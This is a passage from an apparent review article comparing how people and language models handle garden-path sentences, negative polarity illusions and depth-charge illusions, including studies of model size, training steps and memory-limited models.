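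Suppose a reader says yes without regard to the sentence on a fraction b of occasions, and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. Then, when the correct answer is no,

accuracy = (1 − b) × a

If b is 0.3, true accuracies of 90% on controls and 50% on garden paths become 63% and 35%. The bias shrinks the gap but doesn't remove it, and it could not have created a gap where there was none. The table also gives an upper bound on b. People got 64% of the "washed" controls right, so b was at most 0.36, which is too low to explain the 80% error rate on the "hunted" controls.

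Christianson and colleagues dealt with this bias by adding 92 unambiguous filler sentences so that "yes" and "no" were each correct for half of all questions. Participants in Amouyal and colleagues' study saw only one test sentence, so they could not get used to garden paths, but they also could not learn that "no" was often right. This may partly explain why they were less accurate than participants in earlier experiments.

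For models, the wording of the prompt matters too. Amouyal and colleagues averaged over eight prompts, which combined two sets of instructions with four orders of the examples. Averaging reduces the effect of any one prompt, but it can't remove effects that all eight share, such as that of having to choose between yes and no.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, asked 24 open models about Christianson and colleagues' sentences. Only ten answered the unambiguous control questions correctly. The other fourteen made mistakes even when there was nothing to misread, so their "yes" answers after garden-path sentences are hard to interpret. Models answered yes much more often after the garden-path version than after the version with a comma, and more often when the misread phrase was longer. The effect of length is especially useful evidence because neither plausibility nor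 a general tendency to answer yes predicts it. But the answers did not predict how much the misreading influenced the text the models generated next.

Asking models to paraphrase, instead of asking yes-or-no questions, is another way to avoid answer biases. Amouyal and colleagues had models rewrite each sentence as two, such as "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models got more than 90% of the controls right, and every model did worse on the garden-path sentences. Plausibility alone can't explain the gap, because the control describes the same man and deer. People make similar mistakes. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, people paraphrased correctly 21% of the time when the sentence had no comma and 62% of the time when it had one.

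This is the best evidence in these studies that models misread the sentences. However, the controls have the word "while" between their two clauses, whereas garden-path sentences have no word marking that boundary. Researchers could check whether this difference matters by testing "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods", which also lacks a marker there but shouldn't mislead anyone.

### Seven hard structures

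Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, extended the question-answering test to 31 models and seven structures, four of them garden paths. They posted the study in October 2025 and published it in July 2026. Each hard sentence had an easier version, such as "The complex housed married soldiers" for "The complex houses married soldiers". The table gives the percentage of correct answers from people and from OpenAI's GPT-5, which can spend more or less effort on reasoning before it answers:

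| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, easier version | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 19 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 30 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
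| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 42 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? | 28 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? | 32 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? | 37 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

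The first four sentences are garden paths. The head injury sentence literally means that you can ignore every head injury, although most people take it to mean the opposite.

At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 93.7% on the last three structures and 46.8% on the garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have more of than people do, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation. High effort raised GPT-5's accuracy on each type of garden path by 29 to 55 points, so the low-effort scores understate what it could do even in 2025 and are a poor guide to later models.

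The easier versions also suggest that 46.8% overstates GPT-5's trouble with garden paths. It did slightly worse on the easier versions of the hunting sentences than on the garden paths, so it probably got those wrong by inferring what was plausible. It did only 8 points better on the easier version of the policeman sentence, and "no" is a doubtful answer there anyway, since someone who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights. The sentences about the complex and the chef are better evidence of trouble with garden paths, because removing the ambiguity raised accuracy by 35 and 33 points. GPT-5 always gave the correct "no" about the barber, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain its errors. People got that question right only 37% of the time, worse than guessing, though some may have run out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

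Among open models, larger ones had a difficulty ranking of the seven structures closer to the human ranking. The closest match was OpenAI's o4-mini, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be an identical ranking. Larger models match human reading times less well, but these results are compatible. A model can predict rare words too easily to match reading times and still answer least accurately on the same structures as people. A ranking of only seven structures is limited evidence, and it depends partly on how strongly each question suggests a plausible wrong answer.

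Amouyal and colleagues also compared each hard structure with its easier version. People do worse on the hard version, and models generally did too unless they were very weak or very strong. On the barber sentences, the smallest Qwen model scored 52% on the hard version and 51% on the easy one, an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51% and 80%, and GPT-5 scored 100% on both. They call the range between very weak and very strong models the "sweet spot", and harder structures generally need a stronger model to reach it. For six of the seven structures, at most two of the 28 open models broke this pattern. The exception was the hunting type, where people's scores on the two versions differ only slightly.

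The pattern arises partly because accuracy can't fall much below chance or rise above 100%. A model that guesses can't do much worse on hard sentences, and one that gets everything right can't show a difference. The lack of a gap in GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that it processes these sentences differently from people. Researchers who choose a medium-sized model because it shows the human gap also can't count that gap as evidence of a shared mechanism.

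### Models that can see the rest of the sentence

If the difficulty comes from discarding an interpretation, a network's architecture might matter. Causal models such as GPT-2 use only the preceding words, but a masked model such as BERT learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. Its state at "deer" can therefore take "ran" into account.

Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, compared causal and masked models on 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences. They measured surprisal for the causal models and a similar score for the masked models that uses the words on both sides. After they excluded two models whose scores looked faulty, only five remained: GPT-2, GPT-2-medium and three masked models.

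For sentences like the one about the deer, the average increase at the disambiguating word was 6.2 in the causal models and 2.5 in the masked ones. In both GPT-2 models, the disruption continued over the following words. But a masked model can use "into the woods" when it predicts "ran", so a smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean that it recovered from a misreading. The increase also varied widely among the masked models, from 4.3 in RoBERTa to none in DeBERTa. Baitalik and Datta didn't ask the models any questions, so their results leave open whether masked models reach the right interpretation more often than causal ones. Li and colleagues did question RoBERTa, and its answers matched people's poorly.

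## Negative polarity illusions across model sizes and training steps

Readers can hold on to a garden-path misreading after the sentence ends. The negative polarity illusion is much less stable, and small changes to the sentence or the task make it disappear. An explanation of the illusion therefore has to cover the sentences that don't mislead people as well as those that do.

### When people have the illusion

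English speakers partly accept "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment", but usually only under time pressure. *Lexical variation in NPI illusions* (Schwab, 2022) mentions a Korean study that found the illusion in untimed judgments.

The illusion also depends on how far "ever" is from the relative clause. Parker and Phillips, whose work Schwab reviews, found no illusion even in quick judgments when "ever" came well after the clause, as in "The journalists that no editors recommended thought that the readers would ever understand". Extra words inside the relative clause don't remove the illusion.

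In English, "few" also causes the illusion, but an embedded "not" doesn't. *An environment-based account of negative polarity illusions* (Muller, de Dios Flores and colleagues, 2020) confirmed this in quick judgments from 48 people. "Haven't" and "did not" produced no illusion in either of the two kinds of relative clause it tested.

Czech seems to work differently. Horovská and Lacina (2026), in *Strength doesn't matter but licensors do*, found a clear illusion among 67 Czech speakers when the verb in the relative clause was negated, but no illusion in a second experiment with 97 people that used "málokdy" ("rarely") instead. They suggest that negation sits higher in the structure of a Czech sentence than an English one, so it can more easily affect words outside its clause.

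The illusion also varies between NPIs. Schwab found it for German "jemals" ("ever") but not for "so recht" (roughly "really"). "Jemals" strengthens a negative statement, while "so recht" softens it, as "all that often" does in "She hasn't been to London all that often". Parker and Phillips had reported an illusion for English "ever" but not for "any", though "any" came later in their sentences. A larger study, *Negative polarity illusions are robust with both 'ever' and 'any'*, put both words in the same position and found comparable illusions.

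### What might cause it

On the retrieval account, "ever" prompts readers to search memory for a word that is negative and in the right position. "No" is negative but in the wrong position, and readers sometimes retrieve it anyway, as they might retrieve "cabinets" when they reach "were". But "did not" is just as negative, so the account wrongly predicts that it would mislead readers too. Simulations based on this account also failed to reproduce the effect of distance.

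Another account attributes the illusion to pragmatic inference. Saying that the red apples are sweet suggests that the other apples are not. Similarly, a sentence about the authors that no critics recommended may suggest that the authors whom critics did recommend have not ever received acknowledgment. "Ever" is acceptable in the implied sentence, which could make readers more tolerant of it in the actual one. Zhang and Gibson object that "did not recommend" should invite the same inference. Schwab notes the possible reply that "no" makes the contrast more noticeable.

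Orth and colleagues explain the illusion through quantifier scope. Quantifiers are words like "no" and "few" that specify how many, and a quantifier's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to. When readers reach "ever", they may briefly try a structure in which "no" applies to the whole sentence, then reject it as ungrammatical. This explains why "not", which isn't a quantifier, has no effect in English. But it doesn't fit the Czech results, where negation causes the illusion and the quantifier "rarely" does not.

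Muller and Phillips have sketched an environment-based account, which focuses on the whole relative clause. Readers who see "ever" just after the clause ends may mistakenly attach it inside the clause, where "no" would license it. When more words separate "ever" from the clause, readers have already closed off the clause, so the illusion disappears.

Zhang and Gibson attribute the illusion to noisy memory for determiners, words such as "the", "no" and "many" that introduce a noun. Readers remember these short, predictable words poorly and reconstruct them from what is likely. They may therefore remember "The authors that no critics recommended" as "No authors that the critics recommended", which does license "ever". Time pressure would make the memory worse. "Not" would cause no illusion because readers can't swap it with "the". The account explains "so recht" less well, since a reader who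 had swapped the determiners should accept any NPI.

Czech may be less of a problem for it than it first seems, because Czech marks negation with a prefix on the verb, and readers might misremember which of two verbs had the prefix. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Many authors that few critics recommended

If readers swap one determiner for another, they should do so more often when the two are similar. Zhang and Gibson used three language-processing models to measure similarity by how often words occur in the same contexts. On a scale from 0 to 1, "few" and "many" scored 0.83, while "no" and "the" scored 0.52.

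In each of their six untimed experiments, about 50 people rated whole sentences for naturalness on a seven-point scale. The illusion was the difference between a sentence like "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever…" and its counterpart with "many" in both positions. The table gives the estimates, in standard deviations of the acceptability scale that underlies the ratings:

| Determiners in the misleading sentence | Estimated illusion |
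|---|---|
| Many authors that few critics… | 0.39 |
| Most authors that few critics… | 0.24 |
| All authors that few critics… | 0.21 |
| The authors that few critics… | 0.12 |
| All authors that no critics… | 0.02 |
| Many authors that no critics… | 0.01 |
| The authors that no critics… (six experiments) | −0.30 to 0.11 |

Only the top two rows met Zhang and Gibson's criterion for an illusion, and "all" with "few" narrowly missed it. The estimate for the classic sentence was below zero in five of the six experiments.

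This is good support for noisy memory, because none of the other accounts predicted an illusion that survives unlimited time. But every pair with "few" had a higher estimate than every pair with "no", so the experiments can't easily separate the similarity of the determiners from some other difference between "few" and "no", such as the vagueness of "few". A better test would compare pairs that all contain "few" but vary more widely in similarity.

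### Two verdicts on BERT

Language models generally learn where NPIs belong. *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (Jumelet and Hupkes, 2018) found that an LSTM connected NPIs with their licensors and partly learned the licensors' scope. In *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), multilingual models preferred the correct English sentence about 98% of the time.

Whether models have the illusion is harder to establish. Shin, Yi and Song (2023), in *Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments*, tested BERT on 150 sets of sentences adapted from a human experiment. They hid "ever" and calculated its surprisal from the words on both sides:

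- "No scandals that the prominent politicians…": 1.3
- "The scandals that no prominent politicians…": 10.6
- "The scandals that the prominent politicians…": 12.2

The misplaced "no" reduced the surprisal of "ever" by 1.6, about 15% of the reduction from a correctly placed "no". Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT's processing is close to people's, including their mistakes.

Two years earlier, two of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion in *BERT, a deep-learning language model, learns NPI licensing* (Shin and Song, 2021). They also tested BERT on 150 sentences from the same source, and found that "ever" was slightly *more* surprising with the misplaced "no" than with no negative word at all, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggested that BERT might work in a fundamentally different way from people, who may rely on something like cue-based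 retrieval.

The two studies used different statistical tests, but that can't explain why the direction of the difference changed. The sentences, the version of BERT or the calculation of surprisal must also have differed. Shin and Song don't specify which BERT they used, and their example sentence, about bears and their trainers, differs from the one in the later paper. The effect is small compared with that of ordinary licensing and may depend on such details, so it is weak evidence for either conclusion about mechanism.

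### Surprisal and perplexity disagree

Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, compared three illusions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3, with 32 sets of sentences for each:

- The NPI illusion, as in "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot…".
- The comparative illusion, "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means.
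- The depth-charge illusion, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored".

They used two measures, the surprisal of one important word and the perplexity of the whole sentence:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per word)

The models showed the negative polarity item (NPI) illusion when measured by surprisal but not by perplexity. Only BERT and RoBERTa showed the comparative illusion, and only by perplexity. Only RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed the depth-charge illusion, and only by surprisal. Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are more prone to illusions about syntax than to illusions about meaning.

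They don't explain why the two measures disagree, but Shin and colleagues' figures suggest a reason. The misplaced "no" reduced BERT's surprisal at "ever" by 1.6, but "no" itself had a surprisal of 9.0, compared with 2.6 for "the" in the same position. A score for the whole sentence includes both changes, so the extra 6.4 at "no" would outweigh the reduction at "ever". Researchers could correct for this by calculating how much "no" raises the perplexity of the same sentence without "ever" and subtracting that amount.

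The choice of measure also matters when the relative clause contains other negative words. Zhang and colleagues tested "did not", "didn't" and "never", none of which causes the illusion in people, and concluded that models are more susceptible to the NPI illusion than people are. But they found illusions with "did not" and "didn't" only in perplexity. Perplexity is an average, so replacing "believed" with "didn't believe" could lower it just by adding an easily predicted word.

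Measured by surprisal at "ever", the models showed an illusion with "no" and "never" but not with "did not" or "didn't", so they differed from people only on "never". Familiar phrases like "never ever" may contribute to this difference. The overall pattern is better evidence that the models resemble people than the basic illusion is, because a simple rule that any earlier negative word favours "ever" would also predict an effect of "didn't". With 32 sets of sentences, though, the tests could have missed small effects in the models.

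### The illusion in models of different sizes

Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, examined how the illusion changes with model size and training. He used Pythia, a set of transformers trained on the same text, with copies saved at intervals during training. Differences between the finished models therefore can't come from their training data.

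Paape gave each model 72 sentence openings in three versions:

- No shareholders that the executives misled have…
- The shareholders that no executives misled have…
- The shareholders that the executives misled have…

For each opening, he searched for the 50 most likely continuations of three tokens. He counted a continuation as negative if it contained an NPI, such as "ever", "anything" or "yet", without a negative word of its own to license it. So "ever filed a" would count and "not filed any" would not. He then compared the total probabilities of the two groups:

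score = log P(continuations with an unlicensed NPI) − log P(all others)

"Unlicensed" here means only that the continuation itself contains no licensor. The "no" at the start of the first version does license "ever". A model has the illusion if its score is higher for the second version than for the third.

The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, produced more NPIs after the misplaced "no" than after the correct one, which people never do. Paape suspects the model used a rule based on closeness, since the misplaced "no" is nearer to the end of the opening. The next larger model matched the human order, with the most NPIs after the correct "no", fewer after the misplaced one and the fewest with no negative word. The illusion then shrank as model size increased, and the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, didn't show it.

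Someone who tested only the smallest model could have reported an illusion, because the misplaced "no" raised the score. But comparing it with the correctly placed "no" shows that the model had not learned the rule that people break when they experience the illusion.

The illusion's decline in larger models is also evidence that models aren't merely imitating mistakes in their training text, provided the decline is real and not a product of the scoring. Larger models generally predict text better, so if the illusion came from copying people's errors, it should persist or grow with size.

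### The illusion comes, goes and returns

Paape also tested eight saved copies of the model with 1.4 billion parameters, from training step 256 to the last step, 143,000. Around step 1,000, the model produced many NPIs after the misplaced "no" and fewer after the correct one, as the smallest fully trained model did. At step 10,000, it produced more after the correct "no", and the misplaced one had no effect. The illusion returned later in training, but the correct "no" still led to more NPIs than the misplaced one, which matches the human order.

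He had thought that a model might begin with crude rules, then learn the grammatical one and stop showing the illusion. The first part of the trajectory fits this, but the later illusion does not. The early and late effects probably have different causes, because the model preferred the wrong "no" early on and the right one later. A rule based on closeness could explain the early effect, but it could explain the late one only if the model had combined it with some knowledge of structure.

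These results come from one training run of one model, tested at eight points, so the return of the illusion could be a quirk of that run. But a researcher who had only the copy from step 10,000 would have concluded that models of this size are immune to the illusion.

### Why counting only "ever" can mislead

Earlier studies measured the probability of one word, usually "ever". Paape objects that this probability can change for reasons unrelated to polarity. In an invented example, a model gives "been" a probability of 0.6 after "The authors that the critics recommended have" and 0.3 after "The authors that no critics recommended have". If the freed 0.3 is divided among all the other words in proportion to their original probabilities, each becomes 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times as likely. The surprisal of "ever" then falls by about 0.8 bits, and so does that of "often", "finally" and every other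 word except "been".

Counting only "ever" also ignores the other NPIs, and a sentence might make "ever" less likely but "yet" or "any" more likely. Paape's score deals with this by adding up the probabilities of all the NPIs. It doesn't fully solve the problem of spread-out probabilities, because the NPI total in the invented example would also rise by a factor of 1.75.

A control word would help test whether the mere presence of "no" explains the effect. Shin and colleagues repeated their experiment with "often" in place of "ever" and concluded that it did not explain their results. The most direct check is whether the misplaced "no" lowers the surprisal of "ever" more than that of "often".

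Paape's score also has a weakness that affects his main finding. When none of the 50 continuations contained an NPI, he entered a probability of 0.001. If BERT's surprisals are in bits, it gives "ever" a probability of 1 in 1,550 after the misplaced "no" and 1 in 4,700 without it. A large model with the same probabilities would show the illusion as a threefold difference, but "ever" might not make the top 50 in either case, and both sentences would then get the same score.

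The illusion in the 12-billion-parameter model may have disappeared, or it may have moved to continuations too unlikely to be counted. Zhang and colleagues used surprisal to find the illusion in models including GPT-3, which is much larger, though their version had been trained further to follow instructions. Measuring the surprisal of "ever" and "often" in the same Pythia models would help show which explanation is right.

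### No detail is too small to be missed

The depth-charge illusion tends to grow with model size instead. "No detail is too small to be missed" sounds like advice to be thorough. Unlike "too small to be noticed," the phrase "too small to be missed" doesn't make sense, and adding "no" doesn't fix it. People find this problem very hard to see, even after someone explains it.

One explanation is shallow processing, in which readers don't fully work out how the words combine and assume that "no" applies to "missed". Another is rational inference, in which readers conclude that the writer meant something like "No detail is so small as to be ignored". Some linguists think that "No X is too Y to Z" has become an idiom with its own meaning, in which case readers aren't making a mistake.

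Paape gave the Pythia models 64 openings in eight versions and checked whether the continuations were positive, like "noticed", or negative, like "missed". These four matter most:

| Opening | Literal continuation | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| This detail is too small to be… | noticed | more positive |
| This detail is too small and should be… | ignored | more negative |
| No detail is too small to be… | noticed | more negative |
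| This detail is not too small to be… | noticed | more negative |

In the first two rows, larger models moved towards the literal meaning. In the third, they moved partway towards the human misreading. The largest model's continuations fell between those for clearly positive and clearly negative openings, whereas people's are overwhelmingly negative. That model's result might also be the start of a reversal, but Paape considers this speculative.

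The small models' literal continuations don't show that they understood the sentence because, as Paape notes, a model that used only "too small to be" and not "No detail is" would also continue with "noticed". Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their models, which preferred "No head injury is too trivial to not be treated" to the version with "ignored", although only the "ignored" version makes literal sense.

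Paape sees the growth with size as support for the idiom account, since a larger model has more room to store a rare construction. The fourth row weakens this argument, because larger models moved in the same direction on "This detail is not too small to be", which doesn't fit the pattern "No X is too Y to Z". They may have learned something more general about negation followed by "too".

The trend doesn't clearly extend to comprehension questions. Amouyal and colleagues found no consistent effect of size on answers about sentences like the one about head injuries. Accuracy rose from 51% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 79% for one with 14 billion, so the larger model made the human misreading less often. But accuracy fell from 65% for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to 55% for one with 4 billion. The literal answer was "yes", so a model biased toward answering "yes"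 would do well without understanding the sentence.

### Do people need to correct errors?

Paape uses these results to argue about what causes polarity illusions in people. He says models trained only to predict text cannot reason about what a writer probably meant. If they have the illusions anyway, it may be unnecessary to assume that such reasoning causes them in people. He doesn't claim that models and people are deeply alike, and he allows that such rational inference could explain some of the differences between them.

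The claim about what models cannot do is the weakest part of the argument. Theories of rational inference do not require conscious reasoning. They hold that a reader weighs possible intended sentences by

P(intended | read) ∝ P(intended) × P(read | intended)

An interpretation is more likely if people often say things like it and if a small error could have turned it into the written words. Training text contains many such errors, and a model that could infer the intended word would predict the next one better. After "I went to teh", for instance, it helps to treat "teh" as "the".

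In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) offer evidence that next-word prediction can produce something of this general kind. They trained transformers on sequences from artificial random processes and found that the networks' internal states represented probabilities over the processes' hidden states, even though the networks had seen only the sequences. This doesn't establish that Pythia infers what writers meant, but it does mean that calling such inference impossible is too strong.

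Some chatbots do reinterpret sentences as people do. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), a 2022 version of ChatGPT gave a nonliteral reading to 92% of sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter". It did so less often for sentences like "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". People show the same difference, probably because leaving out "to" is a likelier slip than adding it. Vicuna, an open chatbot, did not show it. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* reports that GPT-4o relied more on plausibility when it also had to do calculations. The paper describes this as rational inference, but shallow processing could produce the same answers. Paape limits his argument to models without chatbot training, so neither result refutes it directly. The same tests on Pythia would be more informative.

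Even if Pythia can't infer what writers meant, the same illusion could have different causes in people and models. It is reasonable to appeal to the simpler explanation only if it accounts for the human findings. Paape's NPI experiment tested just one of these, the basic effect of a misplaced "no", and his largest model didn't show it. He didn't vary the licensor or the distance, and a single pass through a transformer has no obvious equivalent of time pressure.

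There is also positive evidence that people use rational inference. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (Zhang, Wang and Shain, 2025) applied this kind of calculation to the comparative illusion, using language models to help estimate the probabilities, and predicted how strong the illusion would be in different sentences. A shallow-processing account would need to make equally specific predictions to compete.

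A more modest version of Paape's argument still holds. Learning to predict text can be enough to make "ever" more likely after a misplaced "no", so the basic illusion is weak evidence for rational inference in people. A sharper test would be to prompt the Pythia models with "Many authors that few critics recommended have". A transformer keeps a separate state for every determiner, and these states don't fade over time as people's memories might. If the illusion were still stronger with "many" and "few" than with "the" and "no", the pattern that Zhang and Gibson attribute to noisy memory would need another explanation, at least in models.

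## Models altered to test an explanation

The Pythia models in Paape's study were trained on the same text, but a larger model still differs from a smaller one in many ways. Researchers can narrow down the cause of an error by altering a model. They pick a limit that might explain a human error, such as poor memory for earlier words, build it into a model and check whether the error appears or grows.

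Altering a model gives stronger evidence than comparing ready-made models. If GPT-2 makes more attraction errors than some other model, the cause could be its size, its training text or its tokenizer. If two copies of one model differ only in their memory, and several such pairs show the same difference in errors, memory is the cause. This design can also test the common explanation that models make too few human-like errors because their memory is too good. If that is right, a model with worse memory should make more of them.

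If a model makes a human-like error after a limit is added to it, that shows only that the limit can cause the error in a network, since people might make the same error for another reason. It can be more informative if the model doesn't make the error, because that shows that the limit, at least in that form, isn't enough to cause it.

### One retrieval per word

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each head counts as a search of memory, the model makes 144 searches at every word, whereas cue-based retrieval theories hold that people make at most one or two. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, built a recurrent network with a single attention head. At each word, the head forms a query from that word and a running summary of the earlier ones, then retrieves a weighted blend of the earlier words. Because the query includes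 the current word, a verb can supply the cues for finding its subject, as in cue-based retrieval theories.

They trained 15 copies on Wikipedia text and tested them on an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg. In the human version, people memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence and judged whether the verb could continue it. The verb was always wrong in number, in meaning or in both:

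| Beginning | Verb | Problem with the verb | What the second noun matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drawer with the handle really… | open | number | nothing |
| The drawer with the handles really… | open | number | number |
| The drawer with the handle really… | cuts | meaning | nothing |
| The drawer with the knife really… | cuts | meaning | meaning |
| The drawer with the handle really… | cut | both | nothing |
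| The drawer with the handles really… | cut | both | number |
| The drawer with the knife really… | cut | both | meaning |
| The drawer with the knives really… | cut | both | both |

Timkey and Linzen took the attention at the verb as a measure of which noun a reader would retrieve:

relative attention = attention to subject / (attention to subject + attention to other noun)

When this value is lower, a reader should retrieve the wrong noun and miss the problem more often. Both kinds of attractor lowered it. When the verb was wrong in both ways, the effects of grammatical number and meaning added up, as they do in people. The network had learned to use both features on its own, whereas researchers had to choose the features by hand for older retrieval models.

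The model's results differed from the human data in two details. Number affected attention more than meaning did, while in people the two effects were equally large. With no attractor present, people rejected 75% to 90% of the verbs, but relative attention was only 0.53 to 0.56, so the head attended to "handle" almost as much as to "drawer". The head can spread its attention over several words, so limiting it to a single retrieval is a looser constraint than the one in the theory.

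The experiment also can't show that the limit caused the attraction, because surprisal from ordinary GPT-2, with all 144 heads, showed the same pattern as people. The single head does provide a measure that is easy to interpret. In GPT-2, by contrast, one head that links verbs to subjects showed attraction by grammatical number but not by meaning, another showed the reverse, and it isn't clear how to combine them. Researchers could test the limit's effect directly by training this network with one, four and sixteen heads and checking whether attraction weakens as heads are added.

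### Memory that fades

According to Oh and Linzen, a model's long-term and short-term memory both exceed a person's. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's training text contained up to 15 trillion, and a model retains far more of the facts and phrases in its text. A transformer's short-term record of earlier words also doesn't fade. Oh and Linzen suspect that this short-term advantage explains why transformers show little agreement attraction and only small garden-path effects. They call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary text that wasn't designed to vary the demands on memory.

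Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, made a small transformer's memory fade by subtracting a penalty for distance:

attention score = match between query and label − m × distance in tokens

Attention depends on the exponential of this score, so it falls exponentially with distance. Before the weights are rescaled to add up to one, a word ten tokens back keeps about 8% of the weight it would otherwise have if m = 1/4, and about 96% if m = 1/256. Each layer had four heads, with values of m from 1/4 down to 1/256, so attention fell quickly with distance in some heads and hardly at all in others.

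Adding the penalty to a finished model made its surprisals slightly worse at predicting reading times. On a measure of fit summed over six collections of reading data, where higher is better, the score fell from 2,149 to 2,088. A model trained with the penalty from the start scored 2,553, higher than any version that used the same m for every head.

This apparent support for a fading memory has another possible explanation, because the retrained model also predicted text better than the original. Among models this small, better prediction of text generally goes with better prediction of reading times. The penalty may have helped by making a weak model better at predicting text, rather than by making it forget as people do.

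Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained pairs of transformers from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order, so that only memory differed. In one model of each pair, memory stayed intact for a few words and then faded at a fixed rate. These forgetful models predicted text slightly better and scored one to two percentage points higher on a grammar test, but they predicted reading times worse, both in self-paced reading and in eye-tracking. Thamma and Heilbron conclude that giving a model a human-like constraint doesn't necessarily make its behaviour more human-like.

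The two studies may disagree because Clark and colleagues let heads forget at different rates. Neither study measured agreement attraction or garden-path effects, so they are only indirect evidence about human errors. However, the forgetful copies improved on several areas of grammar, including subject-verb agreement, which suggests that fading memory doesn't cause attraction. If it did, the copies should have become less accurate on agreement. But average accuracy on agreement doesn't measure attraction, and the relevant human weakness may be confusing similar nouns rather than forgetting distant ones. Oh and Linzen recommend building models with that kind of interference too.

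### Keeping only the likeliest structures

For garden-path sentences, the obvious limit to test is how many structures a reader can keep in mind. A model that still has the right structure available at "remained" should predict the word better than a reader who has discarded that structure. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested whether this difference explains why models predict such small slowdowns.

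GPT-2 has no explicit list of structures that anyone could shorten. They therefore used recurrent neural network grammars, which are networks that build the structure of a sentence while predicting its words. The procedure at each word is:

1. Extend the current structures to include the new word, and calculate the probability of each result.
2. Keep the k most probable structures and discard the rest.
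3. Predict the next word separately from each structure that remains.
4. Average these predictions, giving more weight to the more probable structures.

The last step uses this formula, with the sum running over the k structures s:

P(word | context) = Σ P(word | s, context) × P(s | context)

Here is an invented example for "The girl fed the lamb", where the next word is "remained":

| Structure | Probability of the structure | Probability of "remained" |
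|---|---|---|
| The girl gave the lamb food | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Somebody fed the lamb to the girl | 0.1 | 0.05 |

With both structures, the probability of "remained" is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, a surprisal of 7.4 bits. If k is 1, only the first structure is kept, so the probability drops to 0.001 and the surprisal rises to 10 bits. In the control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb", only the second structure is possible, so the surprisal is 4.3 bits. The garden-path effect is therefore 3.1 bits with two structures and 5.6 bits with one.

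Timkey, Dillon and Linzen trained 20 of these networks and ran each with twelve values of k between 1 and 1,000. They took the sentences and reading times from Huang and colleagues' study, and used the filler sentences to convert bits into milliseconds, as earlier studies had done.

Keeping fewer structures (a smaller k) increased the garden-path effect, which was largest when k was between 2 and 10 and shrank to a stable level as k grew. At small values of k, the networks also assigned the correct structure a smaller share of the probability before the disambiguating word, as the hypothesis predicts.

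The exception was k = 1, where the effect was smallest, although the invented example would lead us to expect the largest. That expectation depends on the network handling the control sentence correctly. But a network that keeps a single structure often picks a bad one early and can't recover, even when the sentence is unambiguous. "Remained" then fits badly in both versions, so its surprisal is high in both and the difference is small. This makes k = 1 a poor model of a serial reader, because in serial theories the reader can also repair mistakes.

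To find out how large the predicted effects could get, the researchers sorted the 1,000 structures by hand and calculated surprisal using only those with the wrong reading, so that the network misread the sentence every time. They also tested the opposite case by adding the right structure so that it was always available. The version with only wrong readings predicted larger effects, but both versions fell short of the human slowdown by orders of magnitude.

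In the invented example, once only the wrong structure remains, the effect is 5.6 bits, or about 11 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit. Discarding more structures can't increase it, because the effect now depends on how improbable "remained" is under the wrong structure. The networks give the word too much probability under that structure, even though it is ungrammatical there.

A stricter network would predict a larger effect, but if only the wrong structure remained and it gave "remained" a probability of zero, the word's surprisal would be infinite, and people do eventually read on. Theories of reanalysis explain how a reader left with only that structure could recover. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen suggest a two-stage account, in which surprisal explains ordinary difficulty and a sudden spike in surprisal triggers reanalysis.

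The results also conflict with each other. The model predicted reading times on the ordinary filler sentences best when k was large, with little improvement beyond about 25. But the value of k that best predicted ordinary reading did not give the most human-like garden-path effects, although it should if people can keep a fixed number of structures.

### Losing the right structure by chance

Readers might also lose structures at random. If they work like a particle filter, a method from statistics, they hold a fixed number of guesses about the structure and redraw them after every word in proportion to their probability, so an unlikely structure can disappear by chance. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, prove that this raises average surprisal, most of all when a word supports the structure readers had thought unlikely.
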